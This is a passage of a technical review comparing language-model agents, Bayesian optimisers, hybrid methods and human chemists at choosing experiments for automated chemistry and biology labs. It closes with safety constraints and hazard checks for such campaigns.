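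Each method had only one run per target, which is the main weakness of the test. If the two methods were equally likely to win on each target, the agent would still win all three one time in eight. Qin and colleagues call for more experiments before drawing a firm conclusion. Two of them co-founded the company that makes the robot, which gives them an interest in the platform appearing reliable but no obvious reason to favour either method.

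### The cost of a random start

The optimiser picked its first 12 mixtures at random and began using its surrogate model at experiment 13. By then the agent had already matched targets 1 and 3.

One rough way to allow for this is to count only the experiments after each method's starting set. By that count, the optimiser needed 9 experiments for target 1 and 22 for target 2, while the agent, which started with five mixtures, needed 5 and 18. The agent's lead on each target shrinks from 11 experiments to 4. This comparison still slightly favours the optimiser, because it had more data when it began choosing.

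The random start doesn't fully explain why the optimiser missed target 3 even after choosing 36 mixtures itself. A different set of random mixtures might have kept it from getting stuck, but a single run isn't enough to tell.

The agent first tried equal volumes of the four liquids, then each liquid alone. This is a standard way to begin a mixture experiment, which needs no language model and would be easy to write into an optimiser's file. Running the optimiser again from those five mixtures would show how much of the agent's lead came from its starting set. Each campaign would take about four hours.

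A random start hurt Bayesian optimisation more in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which simulated the catalyst search that the Liverpool mobile robot carried out in 2020. The search varied ten ingredients and scored each recipe by its rate of hydrogen production. Because the experiments were simulated, the team could run each method 20 times. Each run had 150 experiments in batches of ten, and in the purely Bayesian runs the first 50 were random. Most recipes make almost no hydrogen, so those 50 experiments usually gave the surrogate model very little to learn from.

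The competing method was BORA, a hybrid in which a language model chose the first 50 experiments. After that, the program switched between the model and the optimiser. The table shows the average best rate found so far, in micromoles of hydrogen per hour. The highest possible rate was 28.37.

| Method | After 25 experiments | After 150 experiments | Runs that found the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
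| Bayesian optimiser alone | 0.6 | 11.6 | 0 of 20 |
| Hybrid with o4-mini | 7.5 | 20.2 | 1 of 20 |
| Hybrid with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.3 | 20.7 | 2 of 20 |
| Hybrid with GPT-5 mini | 12.5 | 21.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Hybrid with GPT-5 | 7.5 | 25.1 | 9 of 20 |
| Hybrid with o3 | 10.5 | 25.3 | 4 of 20 |

Every hybrid did much better than the optimiser alone, and with 20 runs of each, the difference is unlikely to be luck. A Bayesian method designed for searches with many variables beat the ordinary optimiser but not the hybrids. The researchers point out that other kernels might do better still, so the table shows how far a language model can improve on a basic optimiser, but not how it compares with a carefully tuned one. The language models were all from 2025 and are no longer the strongest available.

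The ranking of the models also changed during the search. GPT-5 mini was ahead after 25 experiments, while o3 and GPT-5 were ahead after 150, so a short trial could lead a laboratory to pick the wrong model for a long campaign. Cissé and colleagues have no explanation for the change.

### What chemical knowledge adds

The hybrids' early lead came largely from knowledge that an ordinary optimiser doesn't have. The ten ingredients included three dyes, all of which reduced hydrogen production in the Liverpool robot's tests. Its optimiser had no category for dyes, so it had to learn this separately for each one, and would have had to do the same with 100 dyes. A language model can classify all three as dyes and drop the whole group after a few bad results.

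Some of the knowledge, though, came from the 2020 paper about this very reaction, which the language model found in some runs. The paper didn't list the best recipes, but the model could extract rules from it, such as adding bases and avoiding dyes and detergents. However, the paper's finer details could lower the best result after 150 experiments. Looking up earlier work is reasonable in a real campaign, but a reaction that nobody has studied won't have such a paper, so the hybrids' lead would probably be smaller there.

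Cissé and colleagues also gave the models deliberately misleading prompts. The models recovered in only some cases, so a wrong hint can do lasting harm. A false statement in the prompt can't mislead a Bayesian optimiser unless somebody uses it to set the search space. A scientist with a strong but untested belief about the chemistry may be safer running part of the campaign without mentioning it in the prompt.

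The researchers also ran campaigns in which the language model chose every experiment. In some settings these matched or beat the hybrids, and they did best with a batch size of one. Small batches give both language models and optimisers new results more often, but a language model has to reason again after each batch, which uses more energy and costs more money.

Language models can also fail in ways that an optimiser does not. In one hybrid run, Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't produce correctly formatted starting points, and the final rate was 9.25, below the optimiser's average when run alone. Software can check the model's output format and prompt it again if necessary, and a laboratory should test that this works before a long campaign.

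### A comparison with random order

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5, acting as an agent, could find the best reaction on a plate without measuring every well. The best reaction was the well with the most of a particular dye compound. The plate held 28 wells: six oxidants at four different amounts each, plus four controls. The researchers had already measured the whole plate by liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass, so they could run the search in software. Whenever the agent picked a well, a simulated instrument returned the stored file for it.

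They ran 23 of these campaigns, with limits from 1 to 28 injections (an injection is one measurement of one well). No campaign with a limit of one or two found the best well. Two of the three with a limit of four did, as did every campaign with a limit of eight or more. The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 if the wells were measured in random order. At 15 minutes per injection, that saves nearly two hours, but the agent's reasoning added 10 to 24 minutes in campaigns with limits of 8 to 24.

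Random order is a weak baseline on such a regular plate. The best well contained potassium permanganate at the highest of the four amounts. A technician who measured the highest amount of each oxidant first, taking the six oxidants in random order, would have reached that well after 3.5 injections on average and six at most. Nobody could have been sure beforehand that the highest amount would be best, but it is an obvious place to start, and starting there would have beaten the agent on this plate. Liu and colleagues did not test a fixed schedule or a Bayesian optimiser, and they say that a fair comparison would need both.

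The agent also searched differently when it was allowed more injections. In the one campaign with a limit of 28, enough for every well, it worked through the plate in order and didn't reach the best well until injection 21. That is sensible if every well will be measured anyway, but a poor strategy if the campaign might be cut short. A comparison of two methods therefore has to give both the same limit and tell the language model what it is. The ordinary acquisition functions in most optimisers don't take into account the number of experiments left.

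These results cover only the choice of which finished reactions to measure. The agent couldn't propose a seventh oxidant or an amount between two of the four used, though an optimiser choosing new experiments often can.

### Language models against chemists

In many laboratories, chemists choose the experiments without an optimiser. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues compared a language model with chemists at choosing experiments for a physical robot at Liverpool. The study had no Bayesian campaign, so it can't show whether a language model or a Bayesian optimiser is better, but it gives the most detailed record of how a language model searches when the problem is large.

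The robot could combine 25 ingredients (13 liquids and 12 powders) in a vial. It then shone light on the vial and measured the hydrogen produced. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the first 23 batches of 16 experiments. A team of four chemists and the model then continued separately for ten more batches (160 experiments) each. The model did this twice, and the researchers also repeated the last four batches of its first run with a new prompt.

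Afterwards the researchers made the best recipe from each search 15 more times.

| Search | Average hydrogen production (micromoles per hour) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 126 | 8 |
| Language model, first run | 117 | 17 |
| Language model, second run | 103 | 15 |

The chemists clearly did better than the model's second run. Their lead over its first run is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 19. Their recipe also gave more consistent results than either of the model's. The repeats show how reliable the three recipes are, but there was only one human search, and another team might have done better or worse. The chemists also built on 368 experiments that the model had chosen, which gave them a considerable head start. In five later repeats, the best recipe from the model's first 20 batches produced 93 micromoles per hour.

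#### A narrow search

The best recipe at the split had four active ingredients: a light-absorbing organic material called nanoCOF2, ascorbic acid, a platinum salt and a detergent. The detergent had greatly improved nanoCOF2, so the chemists used nine experiments to test whether it would also improve the three related materials available. One of these, nanoCOF4, became the basis of their winning recipe after they raised the amount of platinum.

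The model rarely tried this. The researchers restarted it 20 times from the same point to see what else it might have proposed. Of the 320 recipes it suggested, 194 used the same four ingredients as the best recipe so far, and only two used the chemists' winning combination. Its prompt included instructions to look for substantial improvements and not to optimise too narrowly around the current maximum.

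Searching widely also had a drawback. The chemists used 48 of their first 96 experiments to test inorganic powders, and none of those powders appeared in their best recipe. They tried 88 different recipes in total, compared with 75 and 64 in the model's two runs. The number of recipes matters less than the few experiments that applied a successful idea to a neighbouring material.

#### Errors that raised no alarm

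Yeow and colleagues read the model's logs and found mistakes that had not stopped the campaign. The model made the first before any experiment, when it treated the whole mass of the platinum salt as platinum. Platinum makes up only about 40% of the salt, so the mixtures contained much less platinum than the model calculated. Most restarts that attempted this calculation made the same mistake. Platinum was also the ingredient that the chemists later increased.

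Other mistakes came from failures of memory or data analysis. Batch 13 was an exact copy of batch 12. In batch 15, the model reported that small changes in detergent barely affected the results, although halving the detergent had cut hydrogen production by almost half. It identified this effect only four batches later. In batch 29 it went back to a recipe with 0.5 millilitres of platinum solution, although 1.25 millilitres had worked better under the current conditions, and this affected the rest of the run. Even with a new prompt for the last four batches, every mixture in the final batch again used 0.5 millilitres.

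A robot can carry out all of these instructions, so a validator would have passed them. Simple checks would have caught several of the mistakes. For example, software could compare each new batch with the previous one, or show the model the current best recipe from the database before every choice.

The chemists also had information that the model lacked. The model received only the processed readings, but the chemists saw in the raw traces that the hydrogen detector was saturating, and they shortened the light exposure from 60 minutes to 15. They also saw the mixtures change when they added the detergent, which prompted them to test two others. Neither a language model nor an optimiser could have proposed these, because they were outside the 25 ingredients in the search space. One of them raised the output of the earlier best recipe from 93 to 108 micromoles per hour.

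#### The time saved

The chemists recorded about 35 person-hours of reviewing results and planning experiments over 19 days. A language model can take over most of this work and choose the next batch at night or at the weekend. People still had to restart its analysis in four of the ten batches in the second run.

Spending 35 hours to get a recipe that is 8% to 22% more active is probably not worthwhile for a routine screen, but it is for a catalyst that will take months of further work. A laboratory could also have the model run the routine batches while chemists review the campaign's direction every few days, which would take much less of their time. Yeow and colleagues didn't test that arrangement.

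### Where each method did better

Nearly every row below is based on a single study, and no study varied the number of settings, the noise or the cost of an experiment while keeping everything else the same.

| Situation | Which did better | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three free settings and a smooth response | Language model reached the target sooner; optimiser had the lower final error on one target of three | One study: Qin and colleagues, one physical run per target and method |
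| Ten settings, with most recipes close to zero | Hybrid | One study: Cissé and colleagues, 20 simulated runs per method |
| 25 ingredients | Chemists did better than the language model; no optimiser tested | One study: Yeow and colleagues, one human search and two by the model |
| No usable prior knowledge | Language model | One study: Qin and colleagues, who hid the subject from it |
| Useful prior knowledge, including published work | Hybrid | One study: Cissé and colleagues |
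| Misleading prior knowledge | Unclear; language models recovered in some cases | One study: Cissé and colleagues |
| Noisy measurements | Unclear; the agent spent many late experiments on repeats | One study: Qin and colleagues |
| Costly experiments, so that early progress matters most | Language model or hybrid | Two studies: Qin and colleagues and Cissé and colleagues, both with an optimiser that started at random |
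| Very cheap experiments, run by the thousand | Untested; at the 14 cents per choice of the dye campaigns, the language model could cost more than the experiments | No comparison |

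## Whether language models learn from the measurements, and how they are combined with an optimiser

A language model may choose a good experiment because its training data covered the chemistry or because it has learned from the campaign's earlier results. The difference hardly matters for a well-studied reaction. On an unfamiliar problem, prior knowledge offers little help, so a model that doesn't use its measurements will do little better than guessing. Most comparisons of language models with optimisers record only how good the chosen experiments were, which doesn't separate prior knowledge from learning during the campaign. The dye-mixing test of Qin and colleagues is an exception, because the prompt hid the subject and the agent had only its measurements to use.

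### The permutation test

A permutation test is the usual way to tell whether a model is learning from results or relying on memory. Suppose three catalysts gave yields of 10%, 80% and 30%. The researcher shuffles the yields among the catalysts before showing them to the model, so that the first catalyst appears to have given 80%. If the model learns from results, it should now favour catalysts like the first, and its real results should get worse, whereas if it relies on memory, it should do as well as before. Researchers normally run this test on tables of finished experiments, because steering a physical campaign with false results would waste materials.

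Neither outcome is conclusive. If performance doesn't change, the model may have ignored the results, or the results may contain no useful pattern. If performance falls, the model must have used the results, but part of the fall may come from false results misleading it. Withholding the results is a useful second test because it removes the information without adding anything false.

### What happened when researchers changed the results

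*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) found almost no effect from shuffling. The agent searched for genes that influence a chosen property of human cells, such as the production of an immune signalling molecule. In each of five rounds, it picked 128 genes from more than 18,000 and received their results from a table. The figures below are the average numbers of successful picks ("hits") across five datasets, with five runs on each.

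| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |

Random selection found 30.3 hits on average. Claude's choices were much better than chance, apparently because of what it already knew about genes. Qwen did no better than chance even with true results, so its row provides little evidence about learning.

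The data were also hard to learn from. Gupta and colleagues ran a Gaussian-process optimiser on numerical descriptions of the genes taken from Llama. The optimiser used the results but found fewer hits than random selection on four of the five datasets. A simpler statistical method that assumes a straight-line relationship beat random selection on all five, so the data did contain something to learn. A method can therefore use feedback without gaining from it, and equal hit counts don't show that the model picked the same genes in both conditions.

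Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, repeated the test with newer models and found that feedback had a large effect. In each of ten rounds, their agent picked 100 genes from about 8,000, looking for ones that change a particular feature of cell images when switched off. They tested ten image features and ran each condition ten times per feature. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 29.3 hits with true results, 20.4 with no results and 18.4 with shuffled results. Most of the drop from true to shuffled results therefore came from losing real information, and false information accounted for only about two hits. A Gaussian-process optimiser averaged 19.5 hits, though the team gave it a deliberately basic measure of gene similarity.

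However, ordinary code helped find patterns among the successful genes. Related genes often have names that begin with the same letters, and the program added the most common beginnings among the successful genes to the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that the whole system learned, but not how much the language model would have learned from the raw list of genes.

Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, tested several families of language models on gene-editing data. They withheld the results instead of shuffling them, so the prompt listed the earlier choices but not which had been hits. Every language model did worse without the results. All of them did worse than AssayFormer, a much smaller model that the team had trained on 1,349 earlier gene screens specifically to use results. AssayFormer also gained more from the feedback.

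In *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had to build a statistical classifier. It started with eight recorded trials, tested three more configurations out of 96 and submitted a final choice. Reassigning the scores among the eight starting records lowered the average final score from 0.618 to 0.359, even though the three new measurements were true. Moving intact records to different positions or consistently renaming the configurations made almost no difference, so the agent was responding to the scores and not to the order or the labels.

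The fall does not show how well the agent learns. Xu and colleagues also ran a simple program that tested three random configurations and submitted the one with the highest recorded score. Its score fell too, from 0.610 to 0.443, presumably because it sometimes submitted a configuration with a falsely high score. With true records, the agent beat this program by only 0.008. The agent clearly relied on the scores, but on this task that gave it almost no advantage over random search.

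A test can also miss an effect if it shuffles too little. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2026) describe in *FGSS-BO* an optimiser in which a language model keeps a list of hypotheses and updates it from the results. They shuffled only the feedback to that list, while the part of the system that predicts results kept the true history. The effects were mixed and could have been due to chance. The test gives some evidence about the value of the list, but does not show whether the system as a whole learns.

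### Over-reaction and staying close to earlier experiments

A model can learn from results and still use them badly. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, tested five models on seven tables of finished experiments, including reactions, proteins and catalysts. They scored each model's choices and also estimated its beliefs during the search. To estimate the beliefs, they had a second language model read the reasoning and assign a probability to each option, such as the chance that a given ligand belonged to the best recipe.

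The researchers then checked whether changes in the models' beliefs were predictable. The direction of a rational update can't be predicted from the current belief, because a chemist who expects to be more confident in a ligand after tomorrow's experiment should already be more confident today. The models' updates were predictable, as high probabilities tended to fall and low ones to rise. This is the pattern of over-reaction, in which a belief moves too far on weak evidence and later moves back. All the models showed it, and their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones.

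The models also chose experiments close to those already in the prompt, which Akke and colleagues call "context-stickiness". They mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning records, but this was almost unrelated to how new the chosen experiments were. Telling the models to explore more didn't help. In Yeow and colleagues' experiments on a physical robot, GPT-5.1 similarly proposed mostly variations on its best recipe, despite instructions not to.

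Context-stickiness could also explain Gupta and colleagues' result. Shuffling changes the scores but leaves the same experiments in the prompt. If a model mainly picks neighbours of those experiments, its choices may change little even though it does react to the scores.

Chemical knowledge didn't make up for these weaknesses. The researchers compared prompts with full chemical names, prompts with generic labels and chemical properties, and prompts that replaced everything with unrelated words such as "birch". Compared with the unrelated words, chemical information was worth about one batch of experiments on average (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 2.6 batches). The language models beat the best statistical method on two of the seven datasets, but no set-up beat it on average. The statistical methods also started with a random batch, but they were stronger than an untuned optimiser because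 the researchers took most of the statistical models from papers that had tuned them for the same data.

### Updating by Bayes' rule

Language models may over-react to results partly because they get the arithmetic wrong, and they can hand that arithmetic to a program. Suppose a protein is equally likely to belong to class A or class B, and a test is positive for 80% of class A and 20% of class B. One positive result should raise the probability of class A from 50% to 80%, and a second, independent positive result should raise it to 94%. Researchers can calculate these figures with Bayes' rule and compare them with the probabilities a model states.

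*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether language models follow Bayes' rule when they learn from results. It used an invented world of proteins and laboratory tests, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Models that answered without reasoning first generally broke the rule. Reasoning models calculated the simpler probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also write and run code, they came close to the right answer even in cases with no exact formula.

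This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because in the invented world somebody has specified how likely each result is under each hypothesis. In a real campaign, nobody can tell the language model how likely a 60% yield is if a particular ligand is the best one, so it has to build a model of the reaction as well as update it. Qin and colleagues' dye agent did both by fitting curves in Python, but absorbance follows an unusually simple curve.

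Calculating probabilities correctly also doesn't guarantee a good next experiment. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026), ten language models tried to identify which of 20 mechanisms governed a simulated catalytic reaction. After each experiment, software fitted all 20 mechanisms to the data and scored how well each one matched. The weaker models often read these scores correctly and could explain how the leading mechanisms differed, but they were less reliable at predicting what an experiment would show under each one. The evidence that they also designed less useful experiments was weaker. The stronger models identified the mechanism more often than a Bayesian optimiser did, but the optimiser had only five experiments per reaction, two of them chosen without its surrogate model, and no description of the mechanisms.

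### When to repeat a measurement

Repeating an experiment that gave a high reading helps tell a good recipe from a lucky measurement, but uses an experiment that could have tried something new. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, measured how five language models handle this choice in a simulated protein campaign of 60 measurements. Each reading had random noise with a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value. The models had no tools, but saw every earlier reading.

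The table shows the share of measurements that were repeats and the true value of the candidate each model finally chose. "Invented" is a set of proteins with computer-generated values, and GB1 is a real protein whose variants other researchers had already measured. The best possible value in both is 8.76. The fixed rule tries small changes to its best candidate and remeasures that candidate a set number of times per round.

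| Method | Repeats, invented | Final choice, invented | Repeats, GB1 | Final choice, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Fixed rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Three models repeated measurements far too often. On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of 2.4 different candidates per campaign. The models probably repeated because they ran out of new candidates to propose. Most variants of a protein don't work, and the simulator rejected orders for those, so reordering a known variant was an easy way to place a valid order. Noise was not the main reason, since these models still spent at least half their measurements on repeats when every reading was exact. Giving the models a summary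 of the readings hardly changed the repeat rate, but giving them a list of untried candidates reduced it for all three. On GB1, the list also closed most of the gap between the fixed rule and the two models with the worst final choices.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem on the invented proteins and often chose a winner from a single reading. For a candidate with a true value of 7.6, one reading has a standard deviation of about 0.55, which is larger than the gap between any two final choices in that column. Averaging four readings would halve that standard deviation. Karim and Keon replaced the model's last round with repeats of its top candidates, but this recovered only about a quarter of what the model had lost by picking the wrong one. By then, the model had probably spent several rounds searching near candidates that had scored well by chance.

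The fixed rule had one advantage, because the researchers chose its number of repeats after seeing which number worked best. A laboratory could still copy its main feature by writing a repeat policy into the campaign program instead of letting the language model decide on each repeat.

### Why the findings differ

The best-supported explanation for the disagreement between the two gene studies is that they used different models. When Wainrib and colleagues ran the same agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, true results raised the average only from 20.1 hits to 21.8, which could have been chance. With Sonnet 4.6, the gain was 8.9 hits. About 45% of the genes that Sonnet 4.5 proposed were real genes from sensible families but weren't in the available library, so the program replaced them with random picks. For Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 9%. A model may therefore learn from its results but show no benefit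 because it can't turn what it learned into valid requests. Sonnet 4.6 probably improved in other ways too, so invalid requests may not explain the whole difference.

The length of the campaign also matters. Gupta and colleagues' agent had only four rounds in which to use feedback, compared with nine in the later study, where the benefit grew as the campaign went on. Repeated feedback can also add little when the first recommendation is already good. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), a language model adjusted a system that predicts the results of protein assays. Repeated feedback brought no detectable advantage over a single recommendation at the start (ranking scores of 0.590 and 0.600), although the study was not designed to show that the two are equally good.

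The studies also measure different things. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) defines the permutation test by whether the model's selections change, Gupta and colleagues counted hits, and Akke and colleagues measured beliefs, which they found moved too much. A model could over-react to every result, change its selections each time and still find the same number of hits.

Together, the newer studies are good evidence that language models use their measurements. But in several of them, simpler or specially trained methods used the same measurements better, which is a good reason to combine a language model with an optimiser. A laboratory with a table of past experiments can run the permutation test on its own set-up, and should repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

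### Letting the model start and the optimiser finish

The simplest combination uses the language model when there are few results and a statistical method afterwards. The hybrids of Cissé and colleagues began this way. Edwards and colleagues selected 100 genes in each of ten rounds, using a language model for the first three rounds and AssayFormer for the other seven. On 20 past screens, the combination found 27.7% of the hits after testing about 5% of the genes, or 5.67 times as many as random selection. It did better than either AssayFormer or the language models alone.

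The team chose the three-round handover by testing different lengths on a separate set of screens. A laboratory with a new kind of reaction usually has no such set, so it would have to guess. A poor start by the language model does limited damage because the model has no influence after the handover, though the experiments it wasted can't be recovered. But this also means the model can't help later, for instance when an unexpected result has an obvious chemical explanation.

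### Turning the model's preference into a prediction

*Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a method, LGBO, that queries the language model throughout the campaign. In each round, the model outputs a promising recipe or region, such as high temperature with low pressure, and a confidence from 0 to 1. The program raises the surrogate model's predictions there but leaves the surrogate's uncertainty unchanged. The acquisition function then chooses the experiment as usual.

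For a result to be maximised, the new prediction for a recipe x is:

μ′(x) = μ(x) + λ × Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

The xᵢ are points spread over the preferred region, the weights aᵢ set how much each point counts, and k is the covariance from the surrogate model. Recipes similar to the preferred ones therefore also get a boost. The program sets λ so that the average prediction for the region rises by the stated confidence times its standard deviation. A preference therefore has a larger effect where the surrogate model is uncertain than where it already has good data.

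In the earlier expected-improvement example, candidate A had a predicted loss of 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the optimiser chose the more uncertain candidate B. Suppose the language model ranks A above B, and the two predictions are independent. The shift lowers A's predicted loss, because a lower loss is better. At a confidence of 0.5, A's prediction falls to 0.17 and its expected improvement rises to 0.031, still below B's 0.038. At full confidence, the prediction falls to 0.16 and the expected improvement rises to 0.040, so the optimiser picks A.

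The paper also proves a limit on the harm from bad advice. The proof concerns regret, which is the total shortfall from the best possible result over the campaign, and it assumes that:

- the language model states one preference at the start and never changes it;
- the optimiser uses the upper confidence bound to choose experiments;
- the true response differs from the surrogate model's starting expectation only in ways that the kernel allows, and the size of that difference is at most a known number, B₀;
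- the measurement noise rarely produces very large errors (technically, it is "sub-Gaussian").

The size in the third assumption is a norm, a number that grows as a function becomes larger or more jagged than the kernel expects. A preference adds a shift, τ, to the starting expectation, so the optimiser has to learn whatever difference remains. If f is the true response, the size of that remainder can't exceed the two sizes added together:

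‖f − μ − τ‖ ≤ B₀ + ‖τ‖

Good advice makes the remainder smaller, which tightens the guaranteed limit on regret. Bad advice makes the remainder larger, but only by a fixed amount, so the limit stays within a constant multiple of the one for ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

LGBO doesn't meet the first assumption, because it requests a new preference in every round. The paper argues that a well-informed model's preferences tend to stay in similar regions, which is plausible but isn't part of the proof, so its claim that the working method is "provably safe" is too strong. The theorem also guarantees little for a short campaign. With a budget of 30 experiments, even if regret only doubled, the campaign could end before it finds a good recipe.

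In physical experiments to find better electrolytes for iron–chromium batteries, LGBO reached 90% of the best observed value within six rounds, while ordinary Bayesian optimisation and other language-model methods needed more than ten.

### Beacon's coin flip

At each step, Beacon, the hybrid optimiser in EOS, chooses at random between the language model and the Bayesian optimiser rather than merging their suggestions. UNC Robotics describes this choice as a weighted coin flip whose odds the user can change. At the default even odds, Beacon would pick the language model between 9 and 19 times in about 96% of 28-step campaigns.

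The language model and the optimiser both learn from all the results, whichever of them chose the experiment, although by default the language model sees only the 50 most recent runs. It can also see information the optimiser doesn't get, such as the scientist's notes or the separate red, green and blue readings used to calculate the loss in a colour-mixing experiment. From those readings it could tell that a mixture is too red, whereas the loss measures only how far the mixture is from the target.

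Beacon checks that a suggestion is within the search space and by default retries an invalid one up to three times before the Bayesian method takes over. It doesn't check whether a valid suggestion is sensible. If the language model's advice is useless, about half of the experiments after the initial design are wasted at the default odds. The odds also don't change according to which method has done better so far. If the language model is most useful early and the optimiser later, as in the gene screens, fixed odds will often select the optimiser too early and the language model too late.

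Because the method that proposes each experiment is chosen at random, every Beacon campaign is also a small randomised comparison of the two methods. A laboratory could record which method proposed each experiment and compare how often each improved on the best result so far. One campaign would give each method only about 14 turns, so detecting a modest difference would take several campaigns. The comparison would show how each method performs with the other's help, which may differ from how it performs alone.

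### Letting the model operate the optimiser

In another design, the language model controls the optimiser's settings. Möller and colleagues describe work by Brunzema and colleagues in which an agent runs the search and can reconfigure a Bayesian program as it goes. The program fits the surrogate model and optimises the acquisition function. The combination did better than a language model or standard Bayesian optimisation alone, but the tests used only benchmark functions, not physical experiments.

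Akke and colleagues had less success with a similar arrangement. Their agent could choose the acquisition function, adjust it and filter the candidates it returned. This made its choices more exploratory but didn't reliably improve performance. When the researchers also removed the earlier results from the prompt, so that the data reached the model only through the statistical tool, its choices became about as exploratory as those of a standard Bayesian method. Seven datasets were too few to show whether this change improved the final results.

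The ablations of La Agente Óptima, in which Möller and colleagues changed or removed parts of the system, also support keeping routine data away from the language model. On the six-dimensional test function, a single agent scored better when it wrote a program to run the loop than when it made every request itself. Context-stickiness could explain part of the difference, since an agent that reads every result has more chances to narrow the search too early, but this is only a possibility because each version was run just three times.

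The reaction task in those ablations suggests another benefit of an optimiser. Akke and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 consistently avoided the best ligand in a table of 1,728 reactions, even when it had a statistical tool. Möller and colleagues' task had the same number of reactions and probably used the same table. With the optimiser's suggestions, their single agent, also running on GPT-5.4, reached a yield of at least 90% in all six runs. Other ligands may also give yields that high, so this doesn't prove that the optimiser corrected the model's bias. But an optimiser starts with no bias against any ligand, so it can suggest one that the language model would avoid, provided that the model hasn't left it out of the search space.

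## Approving a campaign and limiting what the agent can do

An optimiser may propose any recipe in its search space, including ones no chemist would try. Nobody can say beforehand which few dozen the laboratory will run, so approving a campaign means approving every combination of settings within the limits.

### Every combination in the search space

Suppose a campaign varies the amounts of an oxidiser and an organic compound, each from 0 to 10 units. The laboratory handles each safely every day, but together they react one to one and give off heat, so the amount of heat depends on whichever runs out first. If the equipment can safely remove the heat from 2 units of each reacting, then 10 units of one with 1 unit of the other is acceptable, but 5 units of each is not.

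Limits on single reagents can't express this rule without also banning safe recipes. A constraint on the pair can:

min(oxidiser, organic compound) − 2 ≤ 0

Here "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. The constraint excludes every recipe with more than 2 units of each reagent, which is 64% of the search space, although the amount of either reagent can still be anywhere from 0 to 10 units. Without the constraint, about six of ten evenly spread initial experiments would be hazardous.

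A campaign can easily run into a much smaller hazardous region too. If 5% of the combinations are dangerous, ten random experiments have a 40% chance of including at least one. The Bayesian phase may be riskier. If the yield rises with both amounts, the surrogate model fits that trend and the optimiser moves towards the hazard, because its data include yields but not heat.

The permitted ranges in an EOS task specification apply to one setting at a time, so a rule about a pair of settings belongs among the constraints in the optimiser file. EOS doesn't validate that file, so if the agent leaves the constraint out, no error appears and the reviewer has to notice the omission. It is safer to keep a second copy of the rule in software that the agent can't edit and that checks every recipe just before it runs. Some optimisers accept only constraints on weighted sums of the settings, which excludes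 this rule. With such an optimiser, the laboratory could split the campaign in two, one part with at most 2 units of oxidiser and the other with at most 2 units of the organic compound.

With more ingredients, the reviewer needs software to check the combinations. The robot in Yeow and colleagues' catalyst experiments could combine 25 ingredients, which makes 300 pairs and 2,300 groups of three. A program can instantly check the pairs against a table of incompatible chemicals. But such a table usually omits amounts and temperatures, and it covers only what goes into one vial. Waste from two experiments that are each safe could still react if it drains into the same bottle.

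### Hazard review

Early chemistry agents checked one substance at a time. *ChemCrow* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that looked up a molecule in international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors and stopped the agent if it found a match. Another tool summarised a molecule's hazards using data from PubChem, a public database. These checks are useful, but they would pass both reagents in the example above.

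*Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing the whole permitted region as constraints of the same form as the one on the reagent pair. These constraints can cover chemical compatibility, temperature and pressure limits, places a robot arm must not enter, and the order of steps. A small program, which the paper calls a safety kernel, runs separately from the language model and tests every request against the constraints. It reserves the equipment, simulates the change, and sends commands to the hardware only if the simulation stays inside the permitted region. It then confirms that the equipment reached the intended state.

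The simulation has to cover the whole path, because a reaction can start and finish at a safe temperature and overheat in between. In the paper's example, an agent requests permission to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, the kernel rejects the request, and the agent replaces it with dropwise addition over 30 minutes. The paper presents this as a case study but leaves deployment results to a later version, so the example explains the method without showing how often it would work.

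A second mechanism, called a control barrier function, acts while the equipment is running. It measures how far the system is from a limit and slows any movement towards it as the distance shrinks. For a reactor that must stay below a maximum temperature, the rule could be:

heating rate ≤ γ × (maximum temperature − current temperature)

The constant γ sets how strict the rule is. With a maximum of 80 °C and γ at 0.1 per minute, the reactor may heat at up to 2 °C per minute at 60 °C, up to 0.5 °C per minute at 75 °C, and not at all at 80 °C. If the agent requests 3 °C per minute at 60 °C, the controller applies 2 °C per minute, the closest permitted value.

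If the controller made this correction during an optimisation campaign without reporting it, the optimiser would associate the result with a heating rate that the reaction never had. The controller should therefore return the rate it applied, and the campaign program should pass that rate to the optimiser.

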